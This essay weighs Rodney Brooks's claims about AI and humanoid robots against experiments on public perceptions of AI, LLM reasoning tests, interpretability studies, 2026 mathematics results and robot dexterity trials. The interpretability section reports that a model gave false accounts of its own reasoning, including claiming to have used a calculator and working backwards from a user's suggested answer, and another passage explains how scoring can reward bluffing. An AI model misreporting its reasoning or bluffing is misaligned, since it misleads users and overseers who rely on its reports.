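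Other studies in the series found a stronger link with use. Among 234 undergraduates, those who knew less about AI were more willing to have a chatbot help with their written assignments. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, people who knew less more strongly preferred AI to a human across five tasks, and the sense of magic explained part of the difference. But people who knew more were keener on AI for tasks that don't seem to need distinctively human qualities. In an argument close to Brooks's own, Tully and colleagues attribute the sense of magic to seeing a machine do something that seems to require human traits, such as judging whether a joke is funny.

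The studies don't compare people's ratings of AI with what it can do, so they can't show whether the better informed were right or too optimistic. If they were too optimistic, ignorance isn't the reason. This matters because Brooks criticizes academics, venture capitalists and startup founders, many of whom know how a language model works. He says that people "keep forgetting" how it works, but nobody appears to have tested this. *Position* (2024), a paper critical of claims about human-level AI, argues that experts are also prone to interpret an opaque system by analogy with themselves, but the argument rests on psychology, not on measurements of AI experts.

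### Talking robots and humanlike robots

Language also affects how people judge machines with bodies. Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Perceived Robot Capability*, showed people videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal while an actor washed dishes nearby. In some versions the robot asked the actor whether he had watched a basketball final. In others it warned him that it was about to move backwards, or said nothing. It dropped the meal in half of the versions. Viewers then rated how well the robot could do 14 physical jobs, such as laundry, lawn work and child care. Speech raised these ratings, especially the question about basketball, which had nothing to do with the jobs.

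The same researchers found that people underrated a large engineering advance in the robot, though they had given it too much credit for talking. The researchers showed 20 people one video in which the robot took 2.3 minutes to fetch the meal and another in which it took half as long, a speed well beyond what robots could then manage. Its average rating for physical ability rose only from 3.66 to 4.00 out of 7. Viewers noticed the difference but said that the robot was still too slow, or that speed had no bearing on other tasks. The sample is tiny, and the paper's participant counts are inconsistent.

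The evidence on appearance alone mostly points toward Brooks's first law of robotics. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review, includes an experiment in which people rated humanlike robots as more competent than mechanical-looking ones. They formed that judgment within two minutes of meeting the robot and did not change it afterward. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) compared three robots that differed in how human they looked, and also found that appearance affected the abilities people perceived. These expectations may also come from the media. *Great Expectations* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019), a survey of 433 people, found that those with more exposure to robots in the media had higher expectations of what robots can do.

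According to the second half of Brooks's law, people won't accept a robot that falls short of what its appearance leads them to expect. In *Judging a bot by its cover* (2010), Paepcke and Takayama tested a similar idea by giving people higher or lower expectations of robot pets. Those who expected less were less disappointed and rated the robots as more competent. This fits Brooks's advice to manufacturers, but the study had only 24 participants and changed what they were told about the robots, not the robots' shape.

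In *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger group of 600 people across two online studies. They used Pepper, a humanoid on wheels with a fixed face, and Furhat, a stationary robot head with a projected face that can move. Participants first watched a two-minute video of the robot working flawlessly or making mistakes in a restaurant, which raised or lowered their expectations. They then watched it fail at a new task. When Furhat explained its mistake, people thought more highly of the robot, particularly if they had expected little. Pepper's explanations made hardly any difference. So a robot's design affects how people react to failure, but the two robots differ in too many ways to say whether Pepper's more complete body was the reason.

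None of these experiments used the humanoids that investors are now funding. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on design principles, says that adult-sized humanoids lead people to expect adult competence, while smaller, childlike ones might lead them to expect less. It adds that a robot's behaviour often overrides the first impression, and that people come to expect what the robot repeatedly does. If so, Brooks's law describes a first meeting or a promotional video better than a year of working beside the robot. The experiment in the review found more persistent impressions, but it involved short conversations rather than a job at which the robot could keep failing.

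### Underestimation and distrust

Brooks says that people usually overestimate AI, but some people avoid it. In slides about their work, Tully and colleagues cite decades of studies on algorithm aversion, a preference for human decision makers over algorithms, and say it can lead companies and consumers to use AI too little. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) describes both tendencies among professionals in several fields, including public health. Some held back because they feared invented facts or serious errors that nobody would catch. Others risked adopting tools because of mistaken beliefs about what they could do. Participants in every field said they came to see AI more favourably as they gained experience with it.

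People can be averse to using AI without underestimating it, however. A doctor may think a model is usually right and still refuse to use it because she is responsible when it is wrong. Conversely, in the study of 1,000 people, less informed participants rated AI as less capable but were a little more willing to use it. Adoption figures therefore can't show whether people think too highly of AI.

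Better evidence of underestimation comes from people's reactions to mistakes. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns against dismissing language models because of failures on deliberately tricky examples, which can obscure good results on typical ones. The survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests how such dismissal happens. A correct answer to an easy question about colours barely raised people's confidence that a model could handle difficult chemistry, but a wrong answer lowered it. That inference would be sensible about a person, but language models can fail at easy things and succeed at hard ones. Treating a model like a person can therefore make people too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

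Distrust didn't reliably help people either. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants overruled the model on 18 percent of questions. They were right on 33 percent of those questions, while the model was right on 39 percent. The participants mostly lacked the specialist knowledge to do better.

These studies point more to errors in both directions than to a general tendency to overestimate machines. People tend to overestimate a machine when they see a confident explanation of something they can't check, or when the machine chats. They tend to underestimate it after an obvious mistake, or when an improvement doesn't look like a human skill. The evidence supports Brooks's law of robotics better than his law of AI, though the robotics studies used small samples and older robots. The word "wildly" in the law of AI is stronger than this evidence supports.

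### From a bias to a forecast

Most of these participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on an online task. Investors have more time, more information and more money at stake, which could make them more careful or give them stronger reasons to believe. Even if Brooks is right that human likeness misleads investors too, their forecasts might not be wrong, as a small calculation shows.

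Let F mean that a forecast is true, and B mean that investors believe it. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the forecast after learning what investors believe are:

odds after = odds before × P(B | F) / P(B | not F)

Suppose someone starts out thinking that a forecast about warehouse humanoids has a 20 percent chance of coming true, or odds of 1 to 4. If investors are three times as likely to believe such a forecast when it is true as when it is false, their enthusiasm raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. If a human face and two arms would have persuaded them whether or not the forecast was true, the chance stays at 20 percent. Showing that investors have this bias removes a reason to believe the forecast, but it doesn't lower the chance below 20 percent. Their enthusiasm would lower it only if they were more likely to believe false forecasts than true ones.

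The participants also judged what a machine could do at the time, while investors are betting on what later machines will do. Someone who misjudges the robot in the video may still be right about its successor in five years. The case against a forecast has to rest on the technology and its costs. For example, the price of electricity makes robot labour at ten cents an hour doubtful, whatever the robots look like.

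## Tests of whether language models can reason

Brooks's strongest claim about generative AI is that LLMs can't reason or tell true propositions from false ones, and have "only the ability to predict likely next words". He cites no tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published evidence against the claim more than five weeks before the essay appeared. A month after the essay, two other groups published results that seemed to support him. Models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which makes his claim about reasoning very hard to defend, though his claim about truth has held up better.

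### What next-word training leaves open

In the first stage of training, next-word prediction, the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log p(w₁) − log p(w₂ | w₁) − log p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) − …

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the pieces that actually occur in the text, p is the probability the network gave each one, and the bar means "given what came before". A term is zero when the network gave the right piece a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks. The formula scores the predictions but doesn't specify how the network makes them.

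A network could learn to complete "36 + 59 =" by memorising every sum of two numbers below 100, since there are only 10,000 pairs. With twenty-digit numbers there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs, and no network could store them all. A network that reliably completes such sums has to carry out some procedure equivalent to addition, even though its training only rewarded it for predicting text. Training may never produce such a procedure, though, and may instead produce a rule of thumb that is often wrong. People therefore have to test a particular network or examine its internal workings to find out whether it memorises, guesses or calculates, because they can't tell from the training objective.

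The training objective does support Brooks on truth, because it does not favour true answers over common ones. If 80 percent of the texts that answer a question give the same wrong answer, a perfect predictor will give that answer 80 percent of the time.

Reinforcement learning can change this, because developers score the model's complete answers. In symbols, training increases the average score

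J = Σ π(y | x) × R(x, y)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers question x with y, R(x, y) is the score of that answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If a checking program gives 1 to the right answer and 0 to anything else, training pushes the model towards the right answer even when only 20 percent of texts contain it. The model still produces text one piece at a time, but its probabilities no longer estimate what a person would have written next. When Brooks wrote, people could already use reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long working before they answer and whose developers had trained them in this way.

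### Models that define a concept and then misapply it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, June 2025) is the study closest to Brooks's distinction between performance and competence. It starts from the fact that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to find the mistake.

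"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible use of the concept valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that matches f* on those questions matches it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages, if it answers a keystone correctly but its interpretation still differs from f*. Exams designed for people would then be weak evidence that the model understands the concept.

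Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to classify, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40 percent of the production tasks and 40 percent of the editing tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

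The main classification figure is 0.55. The researchers doubled the error rate so that pure guessing would score 1. The models therefore got about 27.5 percent of these yes-or-no questions wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that one correct definition may be too easy a test of understanding. When they also required several correct classifications, performance on ten further questions improved only modestly. The second is that the tasks might also be hard for people. Their response to this is weaker. They give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not give the tasks to a comparison group of people, which is a real gap because the study defines its subject by contrast with humans. Part of the test involved spotting psychological biases in Reddit posts, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy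 would miss it there. The study is good evidence that a model can define a concept without being able to use it, but weaker evidence that models differ from people in this respect.

The researchers also tested whether models' answers were consistent with each other. In one check, a model produced an example or non-example of a concept and later classified it. In another, after answering a question correctly, the model wrote related questions, answered them, making some answers slightly wrong on request, and then graded those answers. Both scores run from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for agreement at chance level.

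| Model | Disagreement about its own examples | Disagreement about its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Mancoridis and colleagues treat the right-hand column as a lower bound on misunderstanding. But o3-mini is nearly perfect on one check and poor on the other, and the gap is even wider for Gemini. At least one of the checks must depend heavily on something besides understanding concepts, such as skill at writing a wrong answer when asked for one.

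### Long puzzles

Apple researchers published a more famous result in the same month. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made steadily harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

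The models' accuracy fell to nearly zero on every puzzle once the puzzle passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy was almost perfect at 5 disks and collapsed at around 8. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write out less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving a model the solution procedure made hardly any difference, even though the model then only had to follow the steps.

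Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised several objections:

- Some river puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, nobody can get six or more pairs across under the rules, yet the models scored zero for failing.
- Writing out every move of a large Hanoi puzzle can exceed the maximum length of an answer, and one model's output stated that it was stopping early to save space.
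- When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, several models wrote one with very high accuracy.

The objection about the river puzzle is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version. They point out that models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The objection about length is weaker because, by Lawsen's own estimate, the limit matters only from about 12 or 13 disks, and the models' accuracy collapsed with far fewer. The programming result comes from few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models had very probably seen in training.

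A small, constant chance of error on each move could also explain the sudden collapse in scores. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of the 8-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves. If its error rate was constant, it was about 0.7 percent per move, because 0.9933 to the power of 255 is about 0.18. The same rate predicts only 3 percent success at 9 disks, where the model did collapse. The score can therefore drop suddenly even if the model is no less accurate on each move. But a constant error rate doesn't fully fit the results. It would put the average first error in a failed 8-disk attempt near move 93, whereas Shojaee and colleagues report failures at around move 40.

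Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To avoid the length problem, they asked for a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from 4 disks and often moving back and forth without end. On solvable river puzzles, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

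These results show that the models were weak at carrying out long procedures without a mistake, and that their performance depended somewhat on whether a puzzle was familiar. They don't show that the models couldn't reason, since many people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 written moves. Brooks could not have known of any of these studies when he wrote his essay.

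### Evidence from inside a model

Brooks could have known about *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published on 27 March 2025. The researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features", each of which is active in only a few contexts and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They used the substitute to trace which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. They then suppressed or boosted the same features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

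One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, and the researchers did find such a direct connection. They also found a two-step route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. The model had computed the state as an intermediate result and used it, although the word "Texas" was not in the prompt or the answer.

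Their study of rhyme bears even more directly on the claim that language models "only" predict the next word. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a planned word in the same way, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. So the model was choosing its next words partly to reach a word it had not yet written.

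A medical example involves combining several facts. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, pain under the ribs and abnormal liver tests, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. The model's features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition, were active although the prompt did not mention it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

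Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined. They also acknowledge that the substitute network reproduces the original imperfectly and doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. The study therefore can't show how often the model reasons. But Brooks claims that LLMs can't reason at all, and a few well-tested examples are enough to count against that.

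In July 2026, Anthropic published a successor, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues. The researchers looked for the internal content that a Claude model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much each pattern of internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). These concepts form a small set, and the model can use each one for many purposes. For example, once "France" is active, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent.

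Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this set with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and use deliberately. When the researchers blocked the set, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more demanding abilities. That result partly supports Brooks's warning that fluent language is no proof of reasoning. But it also shows that this model has some machinery for reasoning that it doesn't need for writing fluently.

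Anthropic was studying its own model, so outside checks matter. It invited comments from Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), notes that the findings were still changing during their exchanges with the team, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. It adds that the result doesn't settle whether Claude has subjective experiences, but Brooks's claim about reasoning doesn't depend on that.

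### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a hard test of the claim because a fluent but invalid argument gets no credit. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a model that scored 97.6 percent.

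OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and had 28 of the original 48 problems in Tier 4, along with their solutions, so its models may have seen the answers. Epoch AI's results show no sign of this for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 percent of those 28 problems and 55 percent of the 20 that OpenAI never had. The difference could be due to chance.

The scores also come from different versions of the test. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI revised it in June 2026 and left 43 problems in Tier 4, two of them public. A score of 97.6 percent corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Removing five problems explains little of the rise, because even if GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all five, its score without them would have been only about 42 percent.

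Unlike benchmark problems, open problems have no known answers. One of the best known in computer science is how quickly a computer can multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers, or matrices. The school method takes about n³ operations, and decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 9/4, which outside researchers have re-proved. In November it released an AI-generated proof that 9/4 is exact, meaning that no method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many experts had expected the answer to be 2, so the model can't have found the result by repeating the prevailing opinion.

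There have been many such results, which makes a fluke less likely. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong forum user djbinder, ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Most of the AI results were not counterexamples, which a computer can find by trying many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

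Researchers have checked some of these proofs with software such as Lean. Someone writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and the program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A successful check therefore rules out what Brooks suspects, a text that resembles reasoning but contains a false step. The theorem could still have been mistranslated, so people have to check that the formal statement and its definitions express the original problem. This is usually much less work than reading the proof.

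The checker doesn't record how the model found the proof, but the model could not realistically have found it by chance. If each step offered only ten choices, a 100-step proof would be one of 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Something has to guide the search towards useful steps, and in these cases the trained model does. Brooks could still describe this as predicting likely next words, which is how the model produces text, but that description would no longer imply any limit on what the model can work out. His claim that LLMs cannot reason was doubtful in May 2025 and is wrong as of December 2026.

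### False statements and uneven ability

A model that is good at mathematics can still be unreliable about facts. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, writes that an LLM produces something that sounds like an answer, which is different from an accurate answer. He recalls asking ChatGPT how to adapt a program to Apple's M1 chip. It gave detailed instructions that used plausibly named library functions that didn't exist. He also mentions lawyers and judges who have relied on precedents that a model made up. This is called confabulation or, by most AI researchers, hallucination.

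Lindsey and colleagues traced part of the cause in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a reply such as "I cannot find a record" are active by default in a conversation, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer. After the researchers boosted the features for familiar names, it named a sport seemingly at random. The model can also make this kind of error without intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write, apparently because his familiar name had suppressed the default reply.

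Brooks goes too far in saying that LLMs have no ability to judge truth. This model has a mechanism for distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't, and the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured also separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But the mechanism is unreliable, and users can't see it.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also be false. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total on one path and working out the last digit on another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. On a harder problem that required the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. When a user suggested an answer to that problem, it worked backwards from the suggestion to produce steps that led to it. A model's written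 explanation is therefore poor evidence of reasoning, even when the model has reasoned.

How often language models confabulate depends on what people ask. The best recent indication comes from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, in which about a fifth of the models' answers were wrong. The proportion would be much lower for everyday questions and higher for obscure ones.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily discourage bluffing, because some scoring rules reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, guessing raises the average score only when p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 75 percent when c is 3. Developers can discourage bluffing this way, but the model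 will then decline some questions it would have got right.

Performance also depends on the setting. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive tasks. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard software that connects any company's model to the test. It needed a custom connection to come close to 100. A customer who saw only the higher score might expect too much of the model in an ordinary setting, which is the mistake Brooks warns about.

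### Boxing models in

In March 2025, before the essay, Brooks predicted that developers would surround LLMs with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", and that companies would compete over those mechanisms. In January 2026 he argued that boxing LLMs in makes them better, but that more training doesn't necessarily do so. His examples are the linked citations in Google's Gemini, which let users check what they read, and coding assistants, where he acknowledges real progress.

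The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores supports him, and so does the use of proof checkers. A mathematician has little reason to trust a model's thousand-line proof until a person or a program has checked it. Similarly, a programmer can check code by running it. An assistant that compiles its own code and reads the error messages would immediately catch the invented functions that wasted Brooks's time.

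But a box can only select from what the model produces, as Lean does when it rejects bad proofs. GPT-5 Pro already had web search and could run code when it solved 13 percent of Tier 4, so access to those tools doesn't explain the rise to 97.6 percent. Most of the gain probably came from better models, and therefore largely from training. The distinction between training and boxing is also less clear than Brooks makes it. A program that tests code can block a model's bad answers, but developers can also use the test results as the score in reinforcement learning, so that the next model writes fewer bad answers.

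Boxing works best where software can easily check the answer. Software can confirm that a legal precedent exists, and could have caught the invented cases that embarrassed those lawyers. Checking whether the precedent supports the argument is harder, so for now a lawyer who relies on a model has to read the case.

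## Experiments on teaching robots to use their hands

In a May 2025 footnote, Brooks doubted that robots could learn skilled handling from data collected with gloves and remote control, a doubt that experiments can test. Since then, robots without touch sensors have spread peanut butter and turned a key in a lock. Other robots have folded 200 boxes in a row after learning mostly from recordings made with wearable devices. These robots are still much clumsier than people, and nearly all the figures come from the companies that built them.

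### Why Brooks thinks robots need touch

Humanoid companies expect robots to learn to handle objects from huge collections of examples, as networks learned to transcribe speech, label photographs and write text. In his September 2025 essay on dexterity, Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the raw data into a form that suited learning, and borrowed that form from human senses or language.

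For speech, researchers cut the microphone signal into overlapping frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. Telephone engineers had developed such methods while working out which parts of a sound a listener needs. For photographs, researchers used convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. That design goes back to studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. For text, they divided words into about 50,000 common pieces and represented each piece as a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). Brooks sees no equivalent for touch, because nobody has developed a technology that records touch, sends it somewhere else and plays it back.

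This argument is weaker than it looks. Brooks describes the lists of numbers as the product of a separate early stage, but in GPT models engineers choose only the length of the lists, and training adjusts the numbers together with the rest of the network. Later image models called vision transformers dropped most of the convolutional structure and did as well when they had enough data. A robot that learns from camera images can also reuse the existing engineering for images, so the missing technology for touch matters only if robots need touch.

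Brooks's evidence comes from human physiology. He reports that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. The four types of receptor differ in how quickly they adapt to steady pressure and how large an area they cover. The receptors called Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

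He also describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles as she turns a match the right way round. She eventually lights it, but takes about four times as long.

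The videos show that people usually rely heavily on feeling in their fingertips to light a match, but are weaker evidence that a robot must do the same. The woman had relied on touch all her life and lost it suddenly, while a robot without touch can practise other methods from the start. Even without practice, she lit the match in under half a minute.

Brooks thinks that companies are teaching the wrong thing as well as recording the wrong data. Most train a robot to choose each action directly from its current sensor readings. He suspects that people follow a plan of smaller steps and use touch to adjust each step as they go. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that, within decades, humanoids will do people's manual jobs just as well as people do and for less money.

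### What a robot can learn from pictures

Most of the robots in the experiments below learn by imitation. At each moment the network receives camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and produces a movement, a. The recording contains the movement that the demonstrator made at that moment, a*. A simple measure of error is the squared distance between the two:

error = ‖a* − a‖²

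Training adjusts the network to make its movements resemble the recorded ones. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, minimizing the squared error produces the average of the two paths, which goes straight into the cup. Developers therefore often train the network to produce one plausible movement instead.

Touch would be one more input to this network. Brooks's objection is, in effect, that without touch, two situations can give the network the same input but require different movements. For example, two jars can look identical even though one has a loose lid and the other a tight one. A single photograph doesn't show how hard to twist. But a robot whose network receives a few seconds of video can twist gently, detect that the lid hasn't moved, and twist harder. Cameras can also pick up force indirectly, because soft things bend when a gripper squeezes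 them. So whether a robot needs touch depends on the task, particularly on how much of the contact a camera can see.

Some demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot by moving a copy of its arms, or by wearing a headset and holding controllers. This records exactly what the robot did, but it is slow, and the operator usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. Video of people doing chores is much cheaper to collect, but a human hand doesn't move like a gripper. Brooks aims most of his criticism at video. Figure, a California humanoid company, had announced that it would teach its robots from everyday first-person video. Tesla had moved from teleoperation to filming workers who wore helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras.

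Wearable grippers fall somewhere in between. A person holds or wears a device shaped like the robot's gripper and does the job directly, feeling the object through the device and responding to it. The recorded movements therefore reflect touch even if the recording has no touch data. Brooks gives this possibility too little weight.

### Holson's fifteen chores

The best public test came from Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson, who proposed fifteen chores in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* in September 2025. They fell into five groups, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. Holson chose chores that he thought robots could not do with existing methods. Robots at the time had no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and, he guessed, a precision of one to three centimetres. That was enough to fold towels, but he thought that spreading peanut butter would require force feedback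 and that handling keys would require a hand with many fingers. Brooks cited the list that month to illustrate how far robots had to go.

To win a medal, a team had to send an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the chore without human control. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October with a robot that got through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds.

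On 22 December, the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence published results for most of the list. The table shows the status of the fifteen chores soon afterwards, when Holson wrote his second list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*.

| Group | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with round knob: done | Self-closing push door: not done | Self-closing pull door: done |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang a dress shirt and button it: not done |
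| Tools | Clean a window: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Use a key: done with two grippers, not with one |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: done | Use a dog poop bag: done | Peel an orange: done only with a tool, against the rules |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter: done | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits Physical Intelligence with completing 11 of the 15 tasks, which seems to include the orange. Another company, Sunday Robotics, rolled the socks. Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half.

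Physical Intelligence used robot arms with pincer grippers, on a wheeled base for some tasks and fixed in place for others. Holson visited the company and learned that its robots had no force sensors. Their wrist cameras were close enough to the fingers to show the rubber pads and the object deforming. When a robot spread peanut butter, the cameras showed the knife bending and the bread flattening. The newsletter *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* (2026) reprints a passage in which Holson wrote of his predictions about force feedback, many-fingered hands and wet work, "I was wrong on all those counts." His change of mind matters because Brooks had quoted his criticisms of robot training at length and said he completely agreed with them.

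The robots weren't reliable, however. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an average success rate of 52 percent, with 72 percent of the average task completed, but doesn't give the number of attempts at each task. A medal requires only one good video, so a robot could win after failing many times. A robot with an independent 52 percent chance of completing each of five chores would complete all five about 4 percent of the time.

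The company also compared its main model with one that had learned only from images and text. The main model had already learned from a large collection of robot data before engineers trained it on each chore, usually with less than nine hours of new demonstrations (about eight for turning the sock). The other model, given the same chores, never succeeded and completed an average of 9 percent of each task. The main model did better because of its experience with other physical jobs, which is what companies betting on big learning would hope to see.

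The two gold tasks the company missed suggest that hands may be as much of an obstacle as touch. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. In April 2026 the Chinese company Robotera said its robot had peeled an orange without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds and used a key in 49 seconds, according to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports the same claims. Neither gives a success rate.

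This evidence gives little support to the case for humanoids. The robots that did best on Holson's list had pincers and no legs, although humanoid companies say that a robot needs a human shape to do human jobs. Holson himself favours arms and a head on a wheeled base, which can't fall over when the power fails.

### Doing the same job hundreds of times

A factory needs a robot that succeeds nearly every time. In April 2026 the company Generalist announced GEN-1, a model that it says succeeds 99 percent of the time on several simple jobs. Generalist compared GEN-1 with its previous model, GEN-0, and with a network that had no earlier training.

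| Job | No earlier training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1's training data are directly relevant to Brooks's footnote. Engineers first trained GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of recordings, none of which came from robots. People made the recordings by wearing low-cost devices during a wide range of activities. Engineers then added about an hour of robot data for each job. By the company's account, recordings from wearable devices worked for the jobs involving boxes and phones.

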